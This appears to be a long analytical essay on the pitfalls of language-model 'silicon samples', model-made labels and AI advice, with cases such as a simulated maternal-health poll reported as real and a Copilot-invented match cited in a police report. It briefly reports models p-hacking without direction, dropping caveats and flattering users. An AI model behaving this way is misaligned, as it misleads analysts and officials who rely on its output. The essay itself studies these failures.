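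Errors of this size can ruin the next study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a two-group experiment needs about 15.7/*d*² people per group. If the true effect is 0.10 but a simulation estimates it at 0.49, a researcher who relies on the simulation will recruit 65 people per group instead of 1,570. The experiment will then have less than a one in ten chance of detecting the effect, and the researcher may well drop an idea that works.

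The evidence is weakest for using twins to describe individuals. With a correlation of 0.20, knowing the twin's answer reduces the uncertainty about the person's answer by about 2%. Twins can still help a little in choosing whom to approach, because the 10% of customers whose twins are keenest would on average be about 0.35 standard deviations keener than the average customer. Park and colleagues' results justify more confidence about attitudes close to what a person has already said at length. They do not justify recording a twin's answer as that person's opinion, because even the best simulations in that study gave a different answer from the real person more than a quarter of the time.

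## Experiments that vary the analyst's choices

Every accuracy figure for a simulation applies to one configuration, the combination of model, wording, personal details and settings that the analyst chose. Another analyst with the same question could reasonably have chosen differently. To see how much these choices affect the result, researchers have changed only the configuration while keeping the question and the human data fixed, and the conclusion has often changed too.

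### 252 ways to simulate 85 people

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires for a large psychology dataset. One has six questions about belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. In the other, people rate their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

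Cummins tried nine models, five at four temperatures and four at two levels of reasoning effort, for 28 versions in total. Cummins tested each version with no facts about the person, with only age and gender, and with a full demographic profile. Under each of these conditions, the version answered all the questions at once, one questionnaire at a time, and one question at a time. That gives 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations, most of which would be easy to defend in a methods section.

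| Test | Simulations | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking people on belief in a just world (correlation with real scores) | −0.24 to 0.40 | |
| Ranking people on gut feelings (correlation with real scores) | −0.29 to 0.22 | |
| Distance from the real distribution, just world | 0.19 on average | 0.05 between two halves of the sample |
| Distance from the real distribution, gut feelings | 0.07 on average | 0.03 between two halves of the sample |
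| Correlation between the two questionnaires | −0.40 to 0.78 | 0.26 |

The distance is the average amount answers would have to move for the two distributions to match, as a share of the scale. Some of the poor rankings are unsurprising, since a model given no information about a person can rank them correctly only by luck. Full profiles generally helped, but even the best ranking was weak.

The last row matters most to a researcher who wants to know whether the two attitudes are correlated. Depending on the configuration, that researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, a moderate negative one or none. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with full profiles and one question per request. When Cummins changed only the temperature, the estimate was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

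No configuration was good at all three tasks. Configurations that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires. How well a configuration matched the distribution of one questionnaire did not significantly predict how well it matched that of the other.

Chance does not explain the spread in correlations across configurations. With 85 simulated people, chance would typically move a correlation by about 0.1, but the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.37 even at temperature 0, where a model's answers hardly vary between runs.

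The human benchmark is imprecise too. Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into halves and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations, so a configuration picked at random was about as good a guide to this correlation as a survey of 42 people. That could be useful to somebody with no data. The configuration that most often beat the human halves was a small GPT-5 model with no information about the people it was simulating, which is surprising because the method is supposed to work by describing them.

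### A published result under 66 settings

Cummins then returned to Argyle and colleagues' third study, which had tested whether GPT-3 reproduced the associations between 11 items in a 2016 election survey, such as age, church attendance, ideology and vote. The model filled in one of a person's answers using the others. The researchers then compared how strongly each pair of items was associated in the human and simulated data.

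Cummins repeated this with 500 of the respondents and 66 configurations, varying the model, the randomness or reasoning effort, the prompt style and the amount of information about each person. Thirteen configurations produced unusable output, partly because models refused to guess someone's gender, age or race. Among the other 53, the correlation between the human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. For the original GPT-3 sample, it was 0.72.

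The top score came from a configuration with fewer than 100 complete cases. Among configurations with at least 100, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.78. When Cummins left out gender, age and race, all 66 configurations were usable and the range widened to between 0.01 and 0.86.

None of this suggests that Argyle and colleagues chose a flattering setup. Their model was not among the four that Cummins tried, and the average error in their associations (0.05) was smaller than in any of the 53 configurations. But anyone who cites their success in support of another silicon sample is assuming that accuracy carries over from one setup to another, which Cummins's results contradict.

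Reusing a configuration that worked elsewhere is not safe either. GPT-3.5 with full profiles at temperature 1.5 did best in the election study but ranked in the bottom third at recovering the correlation in the first study. Cummins saw no sign that newer models did better, although the newest models in the two studies were small versions of GPT-5.

### When models label text

Analysts also use models to sort real text into categories, for example to mark each public comment on the $9 charge as for or against, and then run a statistical test on the labels. The model's output is more constrained here than when it invents a respondent, because it is labeling an existing comment.

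Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels and the human labels led to different results. The overall error rate is

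(false effects + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

The first term is a percentage of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no effect, and the other two are percentages of those for which the labels showed an effect. For GPT-4o, this gives (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or about 31%. The smallest models were wrong about half the time, and random conclusions would be wrong 62.5% of the time.

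An analyst who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real effect. When there was a real effect, an analyst could make it disappear in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%. An analyst who used only the seven best models, which would probably reassure a reviewer, could still create a false effect in 69.7% of cases.

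Good labels do not prevent this, because the pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose the city receives 1,000 comments from drivers and 1,000 from cyclists, and 400 in each group support the charge. The model misses 25% of the drivers' supportive comments and 5% of the cyclists', perhaps because drivers express support more grudgingly, and makes no other mistakes. It labels 94% of all comments correctly, yet it finds 30% support among drivers and 38% among cyclists, a gap that is highly significant by any standard test.

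*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows the same thing in a simulated drug trial with a true effect of 1.0. Labels with 15% random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two sets of labels with fewer than 7% errors, mostly in one group of patients, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

Baumann and colleagues found that the style of the prompt (with or without examples, detailed or brief) had almost no power to predict which conclusions would be wrong, although a few paraphrases were enough to produce nearly any result. These findings are compatible because two prompts in the same style may disagree about a given hypothesis without any style being more reliable in general. Analysts therefore have no safe style of prompt to adopt.

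The 31% needs careful interpretation. Error rates rose to around 70% for results close to the usual threshold for significance, where a trivial difference in the labels can change whether a result counts as significant. The human labels may also contain mistakes. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier for the models. Few researchers seem to check the models' labels. Of 85 methodological papers that recommended models for labelling, 48 ignored validation.

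### Newer models

Baumann and colleagues used older models, and 2026 work on newer ones has had mixed results. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. The estimated effect was 0.44 when humans graded the children's essays, and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when eight models graded them by the same rubric. The model whose scores agreed best with the human graders' scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

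They also reanalysed a study of Russian state television, which had found that the news tends to credit officials with good economic developments. Some models reproduced that result, but with others, officials appeared more likely to be blamed for bad news.

Thomas and colleagues found more encouraging results when they asked models to spot AI-written text among human-written peer reviews and to compare food diaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, wrongly marked none of the 100 reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it received ten per request. The five newest models, released in April and May 2026, all stayed below 3% in every configuration with valid output. In the diary task, only two results across all models reached the 59% that a standard test on 100 pairs requires.

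With capable models, an analyst's choices seem to affect the results less on simple labelling tasks that have a definite answer. It would be rash to assume the same of silicon samples, where the model is given only a short description of a person.

### Deliberate selection and innocent stopping

Baumann and colleagues separate accidental risk from deliberate risk. For an analyst who picks one reasonable configuration and keeps it, the accidental risk is the share of all reasonable configurations that lead to a wrong conclusion. An analyst who wants a particular wrong answer needs only one configuration that produces it, and can keep trying configurations to find one.

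Many honest analysts probably fall between these cases, like Misra's user, who adjusts the prompt until the output looks right. If they expect drivers and cyclists to differ, they take a result that shows no difference as a sign of a faulty prompt, and accept the prompt once a difference appears. They may never think of the earlier runs as findings they discarded.

The arithmetic of selection is the same whatever the motive. For the seven best models, the average chance of a false effect from a single configuration was about 27%. If errors were independent, an analyst willing to try *k* configurations and keep the first that showed an effect would find a false one with probability

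1 − (1 − 0.27)*ᵏ*

which is 61% for three tries. The true figure is lower because configurations share many of their errors. With independent errors, the 35 or more configurations of the seven best models would have produced a false effect almost every time, not in 69.7% of cases.

An analyst can justifiably adjust a prompt for a reason that does not depend on the final result, such as noticing, after reading 50 comments, that the model takes sarcasm literally. Adjusting becomes a problem when the analyst decides to stop because of the result.

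Analysts who rerun the same prompt and keep the answer they prefer are also selecting their results. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had models write and run code for the same data analysis, ten times per configuration. The code differed mainly in how it prepared the data, for example in how it treated missing values and which records it chose. Most estimates were not statistically significant, but the slopes varied in size and even in sign.

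### Do users steer towards what they expect?

These experiments confirm one half of Misra's theory of prompting, that the output changes a lot between reasonable prompts. Rewriting a prompt until the output matches an expectation could not work without that variation. The experiments provide little evidence on the other half, whether real users push the output towards their expectations. In the experiments on silicon samples and labelling, a program worked through a list of configurations, and nobody preferred a particular result.

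The study by He and colleagues comes closest to a direct observation. In it, 20 people revised prompts for rating the sentiment of tweets, and eight of them read the model's explanations for its ratings. When all 20 later rated tweets by hand, those eight agreed with each other more than the other 12 did (an average kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Only two of the eight ended with a more accurate prompt, compared with seven of the 12. He and colleagues think the explanations drew people towards the model's way of rating.

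That is almost the opposite of what Misra describes. The gap between expectation and output can close because the user changes the prompt or because the user changes their mind. Either way, an analyst who ends up satisfied has weak evidence. The groups were very small, though, and the participants were rating tweets, so they had no stake in the outcome.

Leung and Urminsky found that people worded queries in line with their beliefs. They also found that prompting people to correct for their narrow searches had little effect, while changing the search tool to return broader results helped. Warning analysts to keep an open mind would probably achieve little as well.

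A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell half of a group of analysts that an earlier poll found 40% support and the other half that it found 70%, record every prompt, and compare the figures the analysts hand in. None of these studies ran such a test. The question may also need to extend beyond analysts' choices, since Thomas and colleagues cite work in which automated research systems frequently p-hacked without human direction.

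### Preregistering prompts and reporting every configuration

Preregistration stops analysts from choosing a configuration for its result, but it doesn't remove the chosen configuration's own error. In Baumann and colleagues' data, an analyst with free choice among the seven best models could produce a false effect for about 70% of the hypotheses where no true effect exists. Committing to a single configuration in advance would cut that to about 27%, still more than five times the 5% that the test is supposed to allow.

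Thomas and colleagues propose registering for the next model to be released, so that analysts can't try out prompts on it first. The drawbacks are modest. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of ten days for an eligible release. In the diary task, the next model also detected real effects about as often as a second run of the same model did.

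Their rule worked reasonably well even when a researcher tried to cheat. When they assumed the researcher would register whichever configuration had given the most extreme result, or the one that had most often given a false result, the next model still failed to reproduce at least 60% of the false results. A researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or publishing every plan after a delay, but they can't prevent it entirely.

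Cummins's results suggest that a silicon sample's configuration needs checking against human data for the specific question, and a check on today's model may not hold for the next one. Thomas and colleagues partly allow for this, since a plan can name tests that a new model must pass before its answers count, but someone still has to supply the human answers for those tests.

The human sample also has to be large enough. Cummins tried choosing the best configuration on half of the sample and testing it on the other half. With 85 people, the chosen configuration gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, where the real one was 0.165, but −0.02 in the second half, where the real one was 0.357. The method worked much better with the 500 election respondents, where the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Cummins reasonably asks why a researcher who has to go to this much trouble wouldn't survey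 people instead.

The other direct remedy is to run many configurations and publish all the results, usually as a specification curve, which plots them in order of size. Cummins recommends this, as do Baumann and colleagues. A reader who sees correlations ranging from 0.23 to 0.84 will not take any single one as the answer. Thomas and colleagues object that the analyst still chooses which configurations to include, and that checklists depend on people reporting their own conduct honestly. Preregistering the full set of configurations addresses the first objection fairly well.

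A full set of results doesn't show which one is right, and averaging them isn't a reliable solution. In Cummins's first study, the average over all configurations was 0.21, close to the human 0.26. But in Yang and Wang's essay study, all eight models gave a smaller effect than the human graders' 0.44, so any average of them would also have been below that. Because models can share a bias, agreement between configurations is weak evidence of accuracy. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If half of the city's preregistered configurations put support for the charge above 50% and half put it below, the city needs to ask its residents.

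## Experiments on how people judge and use model answers

A city that has run many configurations can see how much the results disagree, but someone who sees only one figure in a report has to judge from the text how far to rely on it. Experiments suggest that people judge this poorly and respond to the wrong features of an answer, although they don't always act on the answers that impress them. Most of these experiments involve exam questions, share prices or news articles, so they are only indirect evidence about policy decisions.

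### Confidence in right and wrong answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell when a model is likely to be right. The 301 American participants each read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated the probability that the model gave to each answer, using its scores for the possible tokens, but did not show this to participants.

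To measure how well confidence matched accuracy, the researchers sorted the *N* estimates into groups *B*ₘ with similar confidence and computed

Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |conf(*B*ₘ) − acc(*B*ₘ)|

where conf is the average confidence in a group and acc is the share of its answers that were right. Suppose people are 90% sure of 40 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% sure of ten others, of which half are right. The error is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0, or 24 points. For GPT-3.5's answers, the participants' error was about 29 points, mainly because they were too confident. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The model's own probabilities were much closer to its actual accuracy.

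The choice of questions probably explains some of the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models gave low probabilities, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM 2 50%. People used to chatbots being right more often would look overconfident on these questions.

That objection doesn't apply to a second measure, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%, and participants who read the ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but participants got very little of it from the explanations.

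Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 54% at telling them apart when they saw long explanations, typically about 60 to 115 words, and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to mean much.

The phrases did help. People were less confident when the text began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Their confidence tracked accuracy more closely when the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's own probability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites other work in which stating a model's uncertainty reduced overreliance.

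But better-judged confidence did not lead to better answers. In the exam part of the study, participants also chose their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. They could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to correct it. Similarly, a planner who learns to doubt a figure of 58% can't correct it until somebody interviews residents.

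These results also offer some support for using models. Participants were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5's help, while people without specialist knowledge had scored about 35% on similar questions in earlier research. These were different groups of people, but the comparison suggests that following a mediocre model was better than guessing.

### Why detail is persuasive

In a report written by a person, detail is a reasonable sign of evidence because it is hard to produce without doing the work. Let *E* mean that the writer has real evidence and *D* that the report contains a detailed breakdown. A reader who sees the breakdown should update by

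odds of *E* after = odds of *E* before × P(*D* | *E*) / P(*D* | no *E*)

Suppose consultants who have surveyed residents include a table of support by neighbourhood in nine reports out of ten, and consultants who haven't would invent such a table in one out of ten. A reader who starts at even odds and sees the table should then be 90% sure that a survey took place. A model can produce the same table whether or not it has found a poll. If it does so equally often in both cases, the reader should stay at 50%.

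The same reasoning applies to fluency and numerical precision. A clear, well-organised argument from a person usually took some thought, and "58.3%" suggests that somebody counted 583 people out of 1,000. A model produces polished prose and decimals with no extra work. Relying on these signs works fairly well with human reports, which may be why readers find the habit hard to drop.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that people often treat a model's output as *the* answer, while they are perhaps more likely to treat a person's answer as one input to their own thinking. It also argues that institutions usually reach an interpretation through a recognisable procedure, with authors whom others can challenge, and that a model's interpretation typically has neither. Readers can ask a human author, for example, how many people they interviewed. The paper's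 argument is theoretical, and its comparison with human answers is tentative.

Models may leave out caveats when the user wants a recommendation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gave four models the same statistical relationship in prompts that invited academic scrutiny and prompts that asked for practical advice. The practical prompts suppressed warnings that a correlation may not be causal, but asking the models to check their answers brought the warnings back. An official asking what to do about traffic may therefore see fewer warnings than a researcher asking about the same data.

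### Executives and a share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, published by *Harvard Business Review*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and asked them to privately forecast the price one month ahead. They then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the forecast with peers in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to peers. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

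*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock forecasts by an average of $5.11, and those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts were less accurate than its original ones, while discussion had improved accuracy. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, and the discussion group became less likely to.

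The finding about optimism is more convincing than the one about accuracy. Everyone forecast the same stock, Nvidia, so each group's accuracy depended largely on how that stock happened to move. If it had risen sharply, the optimists might have been more accurate. The ChatGPT used in the experiment also had no live market data, which most current chatbots can look up.

Decimals are also a weak measure of confidence. An executive who copies "$142.60" from a chatbot may be no surer than one who writes "$140". A better test would be to ask executives for a range they are 90% sure contains the future price, then check how often it does. Copied decimals may still lead the next reader to think the price was carefully calculated.

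The experiment also cannot separate the effect of using the chatbot from the effect of missing a discussion, because it had no group that reconsidered alone without the chatbot. The researchers suggest several causes, including deference to a detailed and confident answer, and caution among people who did not want to look foolish in front of colleagues. Another possible cause is that executives absorbed errors in the chatbot's advice. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that models' forecasts from past returns extend trends too far, are too optimistic and give ranges that are too narrow.

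### Trusting advice and following it

People can rate a chatbot highly without its advice changing their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. The chatbot also shared more facts and justified its recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. How much to give is partly a question of values, so extra facts may have little influence on it. The result may therefore not hold for factual estimates, such as the level of public support for a charge.

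On numerical forecasts, people seem to move a long way. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts about municipal tasks, received numerical advice and then revised their forecasts. In rounds where they saw recommendations from both an organisation's AI and a personal AI, their own first judgment kept about one-third of the weight. If the rest goes to the recommendations, a planner who expects 40% support and sees two AI estimates of 70% will settle on

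(1/3) × 40% + (2/3) × 70% = 60%

This much weight is sensible if the two estimates are good and independent, but too much if both come from similar models that share a bias, as the essay graders in Yang and Wang's study did. The experiment had 69 participants and the researchers controlled the advice, so the weights are only a rough guide to what officials would do.

The same experiment tested whether an organisation can compensate for bad advice from employees' own chatbots. Shifting the official recommendation in the opposite direction to the chatbot's error reduced the average error in the final forecasts but did not remove it. In practice, the organisation would have to know the chatbot's error in advance, and its staff might object to receiving a deliberately inaccurate figure.

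In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants each did ten of 30 tasks, which included forecasting the stock market and deciding whether to support a public policy. The model's advice was more agreeable than critical in all 30, but it still brought the decisions of people with opposite initial leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. This gives some reassurance about flattery, although in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, a chatbot's examples made people surer of wrong guesses. Convergence also doesn't establish accuracy, since committee members who all consult the same model may agree only because they share its mistakes.

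### What an AI label changes

If readers overrate generated text, the obvious remedy is to tell them where it came from. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) separated the effect of the label from that of the text by attaching both true and false labels. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale:

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
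| Written by health professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Written by a model | 4.07 | 3.87 |

The AI label lowered trust by 0.20 to 0.25 points, or roughly half a standard deviation. People trusted the model's text slightly more than the professionals' under either label, and they trusted it most when they thought a person had written it.

Discounting text in this way is only useful if readers discount the right texts, and here they discounted the professionals' work too. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites a similar result from a study by Altay and Gilardi, in which readers were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or human-made.

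Labeling text as AI-generated affects what readers conclude less than how accurate they think the text is. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), 3,861 people read an article about introducing a universal basic income in Britain, some with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note reduced confidence in the article's accuracy but did not change support for the policy. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which AI-written messages moved opinions on public policies by almost ten percentage points. Telling readers that an AI or a human expert had written the message did not change this effect, although most of them believed the label.

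Labels may do more to encourage checking. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people news stories with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust. Readers checked sources more often with either disclosure than with none, and most often with the detailed one. For a report that contains simulated figures, the increase in checking is probably more valuable than the change in trust. The sample was small. Publishers who fear losing readers' trust also have a reason to choose the one-line disclosure.

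None of these experiments tested conflation directly. They labelled articles and arguments, where ignoring the label can be reasonable because a good argument for a basic income is equally good whoever wrote it. But a percentage's value as evidence depends almost entirely on where it came from. The New Statesman (2026) reported that the figure Axios took from Aaru's simulation initially carried no label, and none of these experiments shows how much a label would have changed the way readers treated it.

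Researchers could easily design a test that shows officials 50 interviews with 40% support for the charge and 1,000 answers with 70% support. Half the officials would be told that the 1,000 answers came from residents, and the other half that they were synthetic. With the weak prior from the earlier worked example, a final estimate of 41% would mean that an official had ignored the 1,000 answers, and 55% would mean that each answer had counted as a twentieth of a person. An estimate of 69% would mean that each answer had counted as a full person, which would be conflation if the official knew the answers were synthetic.

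### Do people expect models to choose as they do?

A label also works only if the reader thinks the difference matters. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants made economic choices, such as those about risk, patience and sharing money, and predicted what an AI would choose on a person's behalf. They were paid for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was substantially closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants' predictions were also highly correlated with their own choices, so a cautious person tended to expect a cautious AI.

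This experiment comes closest to showing that people conflate model answers with human ones. Someone who assumes that models choose much as people do has little reason to treat "1,000 synthetic residents" differently from 1,000 residents. However, the AI in this experiment acted for a user rather than imitating a described person, and economic choices differ from opinions about a road charge.

### Illusions of understanding

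Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, offer the most developed account of why such mistakes might spread among experts. Nobody can check everything, so researchers rely on people whose knowledge they trust. Messeri and Crockett argue that AI easily gains the same trust because it seems objective and gives simple, quantitative answers, which people find satisfying. Users may then believe they understand more than they do.

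They describe three such illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, a planner with an accurate prediction of support wrongly thinks they also know the reasons for it. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, the planner mistakes the questions a model can answer for all the questions worth asking, and may never learn that residents are mainly worried about something the prompt left out. In the illusion of objectivity, the planner believes the model has no point of view or can represent everyone's, but its output reflects its training text and its developers.

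The first illusion has the best experimental support. Messeri and Crockett cite studies in which people who looked up explanations online and students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated their knowledge. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations increased people's confidence, which fits this pattern.

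Evidence on the illusion of objectivity is mixed. Donors rated a chatbot as more rational than a person, but readers trusted health information less when it carried an AI label. Short experiments on individuals cannot test the prediction that these illusions will narrow a whole field of research.

Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that some of this is not specific to AI. A manager can also feel too well informed after reading a table from a real poll. But a simulation that the manager has adjusted is less likely to contradict the manager than residents' answers are.

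Crockett and Messeri's *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* further criticises the use of models in place of research participants. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* replies that this critique is "correct but incomplete" because it does not separate replacing participants from making research on people easier. For example, studies across cultures are expensive, and combining a model with human validation could lower the cost. The city might use a model to draft and translate the questionnaire, then interview residents who rarely answer surveys in English.

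The two sides are closer than they appear. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), Crockett describes using machine learning to analyse social media and recommends open models built for specific scientific tasks. They still disagree about cases where nobody will collect human data and the alternative to a model's estimate is a guess. GPT-4's success in predicting survey experiments suggests that refusing the estimate would sometimes be a mistake. Messeri and Crockett's argument is stronger as a warning that a planner who has a plausible figure and a fluent explanation may no longer feel any need to ask residents.

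## Documented cases and surveys of use

In practice, journalists, police officers, officials and consultants have all passed on a model's output as though somebody had observed or looked up what it described. The records of these cases show fairly well where readers lost track of where the output came from, but are less clear about how much it changed the decisions that followed.

### A simulated poll in the news

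Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses, a statement it took from a campaign by the American think tank Heartland Forward to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) gives the figures from Aaru's simulation, in which 52.6% trust physicians and 52.1% trust nurses.

Most of the document reads like an ordinary survey report. It calls the simulated individuals "respondents", and nearly 60% of them (67.7% in rural areas) "report" that they or someone close to them has had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. A real survey can measure this because people remember what happened to them and their families, but simulated respondents have no families or experiences to remember.

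A box at the end explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals built from demographic and behavioural data. It calls the company's data "exceptionally accurate", without giving any figures, and claims that the approach avoids the bias of traditional polls. A Heartland Forward press release described the work as a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", with extra samples in nine Southern states. Pollsters interview extra people from small groups to reduce sampling error, but simulating extra people does not change the model's bias.

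A careful reader of the original documents could have found out that Aaru had surveyed nobody, but Axios at first left this out of its news story. *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, a *New York Times* essay by Leif Weatherby and Ben Recht, drew attention to the omission and pointed out that anyone who clicked through the links would have discovered the simulation. An editor's note at the end of Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) now accurately identifies Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm", but readers who don't know what such a firm does could still take the percentages for poll results.

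Heartland Forward also used the simulation as evidence of public demand. Its president said "it's clear now the public is ready for action", and the campaign cited simulated majorities in favor of more federal funding, longer Medicaid coverage after birth and paid maternity leave. Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated the think tank's figure that 88% of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious problem.

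Nobody has shown that these numbers were badly wrong or that they changed a law. In July the same campaign paid for a survey of 1,001 registered voters. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 77% of them said maternal health in America needs to improve, and 13 of 15 policy proposals each had at least 80% support. The results are broadly similar, but the questions differ too much for the survey to test the simulation.

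The finding about trust is more fragile. An error of three points would turn 52.6% into a minority, and the best system Verasight could build was off by an average of 6.6 points. The document also claims majorities for physicians and nurses "in every audience". If those audiences include men and women, and 52.6% is the overall figure, men and women could differ by at most about five points. Real Americans may differ that little, but a model that flattened the differences between groups would produce the same result.

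It is even harder to see where an answer came from when simulated and real answers are combined in one total. In spring 2026 the Public Sentiment Institute, a polling group, added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people, so that agents made up 23% of the combined sample. If 45% of the people and 60% of the agents supported a measure, and each agent counted as much as a person, the published figure would be 48.5%. This equal weighting corresponds to λ = 1 in Misra's formula. The textbook margin of error would also shrink from 5.1 points for 373 respondents to 4.4 points for 487, although the pollster had interviewed no additional people.

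### The match that West Ham never played

On the recommendation of West Midlands Police, a safety advisory group convened by the city council barred visiting fans from the football match between the English club Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The evidence in a police report to the group included a fictitious match generated by Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The report presented it as Maccabi's most recent match in Britain, against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

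Three official accounts let readers follow the invention through the force. Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, set out the early steps in a letter to MPs. For *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. The third account is the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

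| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | An intelligence manager uses Copilot to research when Maccabi last played in the UK, and emails the result to the silver commander, who is planning the operation |
| 17 September | The manager briefs the first meeting of senior commanders on the result |
| 10 October | The gold commander, who sets the strategy, sends the advisory group inaccurate claims about an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam |
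| 16 October | After an oral briefing without these errors, the group decides to exclude visiting fans |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, with a written police report that includes the West Ham match |
| 1 December | The chief constable tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and not from AI |
| 6 January 2026 | The chief constable tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
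| 12 January | The chief constable writes to MPs that the match came from Copilot |

The JC reported that Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs at the December hearing that the two clubs had not played each other. Anyone could have checked this in a list of fixtures. By then the claim that they had met had gone through an email, an operational plan, a commanders' meeting and a formal report, and each step made it look more like something the police knew. A football officer had also run a Google search on the same subject, which may be why the force blamed the wrong tool.

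It is hard to say how much the invented match contributed to the ban. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against the police, writes in its update on the case that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the decision (IOPC, 2026). But the group had already made that decision on 16 October, and Cooke found that the oral briefings up to then did not include the match. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the decision is treated as having two stages. The match could have influenced the group on 16 October only through the commanders who made the recommendation, but it could have helped to keep the ban in place on 24 October, when the group's chair wanted a "wholly fresh consideration" of the risk.

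False claims about Amsterdam probably mattered more. The Home Affairs Committee describes the police's assessment of disorder around that November 2024 match as the "tipping point" for the ban. It also says it has seen confidential evidence that some key claims came from a Copilot query. The police told the group that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. But Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently put there by a pro-Palestinian group.

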